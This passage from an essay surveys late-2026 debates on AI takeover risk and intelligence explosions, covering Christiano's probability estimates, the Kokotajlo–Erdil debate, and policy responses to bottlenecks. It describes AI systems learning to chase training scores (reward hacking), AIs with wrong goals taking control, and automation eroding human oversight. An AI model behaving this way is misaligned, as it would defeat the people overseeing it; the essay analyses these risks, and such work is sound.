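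External limits could prevent this, but only if people keep them in place. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits are "and should be" outside AI systems, so their thesis is partly a recommendation. They favour measures such as auditing, fail-safes and giving each program only the access it needs. I see no technical reason why companies couldn't do all this, but a company trying to beat its rivals will be tempted to give its agents broad access and check them later.

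Narayanan and Kapoor also say that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Development and deployment are hard to separate for an AI that does AI research. The company developing it uses its newest model for its own coding and experiments before releasing it to customers, so society may have little chance to step in between the two stages.

### Power and bad goals may not be enough

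Even a very powerful AI would be harmless if it had the right goals. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Hinton and Christiano's explanation that companies train AI by rewarding high-scoring answers, and that a system can learn to pursue the score whether or not doing so helps anyone. More intelligence doesn't fix this, because a more intelligent system could be better at getting high scores in ways its designers didn't intend.

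*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) grants that AI will have bad goals, want resources and be stronger than humans, but argues that catastrophe might not follow. People might be able to deter the AI with credible sanctions. If they couldn't, an AI with a long-term interest in human output would limit how much it took, because impoverished people produce less. Similarly, a bandit who wants to rob a farmer every year has a reason to leave him enough seed to plant the next crop.

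This is a real gap in the usual argument, but I doubt it would protect us much in the scenario doomers worry about. The bandit spares the farmer because the bandit can't farm. If AI and robots could do all the work themselves, they would lose little by ruining us, and we would be taking up land and energy they could use. The paper's bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future.

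### Christiano's warning

Christiano began the first of his three Hinton Lectures by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called the most important sentence. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be pursuing goals and would "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The US military is enormously powerful but made up of ordinary people, so an AI workforce could be that hard to stop without being anywhere near godlike.

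Christiano thinks a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as possible. A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and at significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed. These figures are consistent, since a risk of about 21% a year compounds to about 50% over three years. He also put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

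Christiano's short-term worry is the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that AI governance is probably too immature to detect problems early and respond properly. The scenario he sketched for Patel also relies on there being many AIs. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes it as involving billions of superhumanly capable copies.

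Christiano also thinks it would be very hard to slow down midway. If a company built a dangerous AI and held it back, somebody might steal the model or the methods behind it and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view.

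The numbers are personal judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. He changed his mind partly because of METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Both are good evidence that AI research could speed up, but they are weak evidence about whether AI could defeat people who were trying to stop it, because solving a mathematical problem doesn't involve overcoming an opponent. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. So he isn't simply overreacting to the autumn's events, but the new evidence bears mainly on his dates and much less on the rest of the argument.

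Ryan Greenblatt's estimate shows even more clearly that high risk doesn't require endless improvement. Greenblatt, whose formula for software progress METR's critics used, expects full automation of AI research to produce four or five years of progress in one year, well within the range of the bounded explosions that Davidson and Houlden simulated. He still puts the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at 35–40%, according to the summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026).

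### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Later in November, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance to an explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

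Erdil attributes most of the disagreement to whether there will be a software intelligence explosion, and he still doesn't think the evidence makes one likely. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot once they do. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

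Patel introduced Kokotajlo as somebody who thinks AI is likely to kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless AI companies slow down substantially, we will probably lose control, and AI systems with the wrong goals will be running things in a couple of years. That prediction is still alarming, but it is conditional and concerns loss of control rather than extinction.

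The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. They didn't think their probabilities were hugely different, and both thought the situation called for a sensible plan, which nobody has. This seems right. People insure their houses against fires far less likely than one in ten, so a government that accepted Erdil's number would have plenty of reason to prepare. It might still choose different preparations, since Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

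They also disagreed about how AI systems that greatly outnumber and outthink us would treat us, and whether it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. We can't learn how such systems would treat us from bottlenecks in chips or data, but if Erdil is right about those bottlenecks, we have longer to work it out.

### What a delay is worth

At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' illustration, a year's worth of AI progress takes about five weeks. If a regulator needs 18 months to write a rule, AI would make 15 years' worth of progress at today's pace before the rule was finished. If bottlenecks limited the speed-up to threefold, AI would make four and a half years' worth, which is still bad but leaves the rule some chance of being relevant. Long training runs also help by giving testers more time. If each new model takes three months to train, testers have about three months to examine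 one before its successor is ready, compared with only a week if training takes a week.

Chan and colleagues worry that AI will speed up some threats more than the defences against them. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly software, so they might keep pace with each other. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

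*My response to AI 2027* (2025) is more hopeful about defence. It estimates that better air could reduce the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediately telling infected people to quarantine could reduce it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, so a disease that now spreads from each patient to 15 others would spread to fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. The estimates are rough, but the defences don't look impossible. However, people would have to install equipment in a very large number of buildings, which takes years however good the designs are.

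So a bottleneck makes us safer only if it slows the threat more than the response. A shortage of chips slows AI research and leaves more time to install air filters. Slow adoption could make us less safe, because it would delay hospitals and government offices in using AI for defence without delaying attackers. Jones gave a similar warning about weak links.

Some dangers could also arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of people who use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Those people would also control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. This risk probably comes earlier than an AI takeover, since it's easier for AI to seize power with the help of people who already have some. The risk doesn't depend on AI having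 bad goals or being much more capable than human experts.

A race can cause harm even if superintelligence never arrives. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, makes this argument about a company that took risks to do well on a hacking test. It compares the company's behaviour to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will go long enough without crashing to win a contest.

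Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the worst might not happen, including that AI could speed up safety research and that society would have more time if AI's superhuman abilities stayed narrow for a while. But as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to notice and fix problems, so automation could weaken oversight just as the need for it grew.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion before knowing whether one will happen, because it would outpace normal policymaking. Their proposals include emergency plans, mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and possibly limits on how fast AI capabilities can increase. Such a limit would be a deliberate bottleneck, which governments could lift once safety measures had caught up. It would also delay medical cures and other benefits, and Chan and colleagues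 warn that a badly designed version could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.
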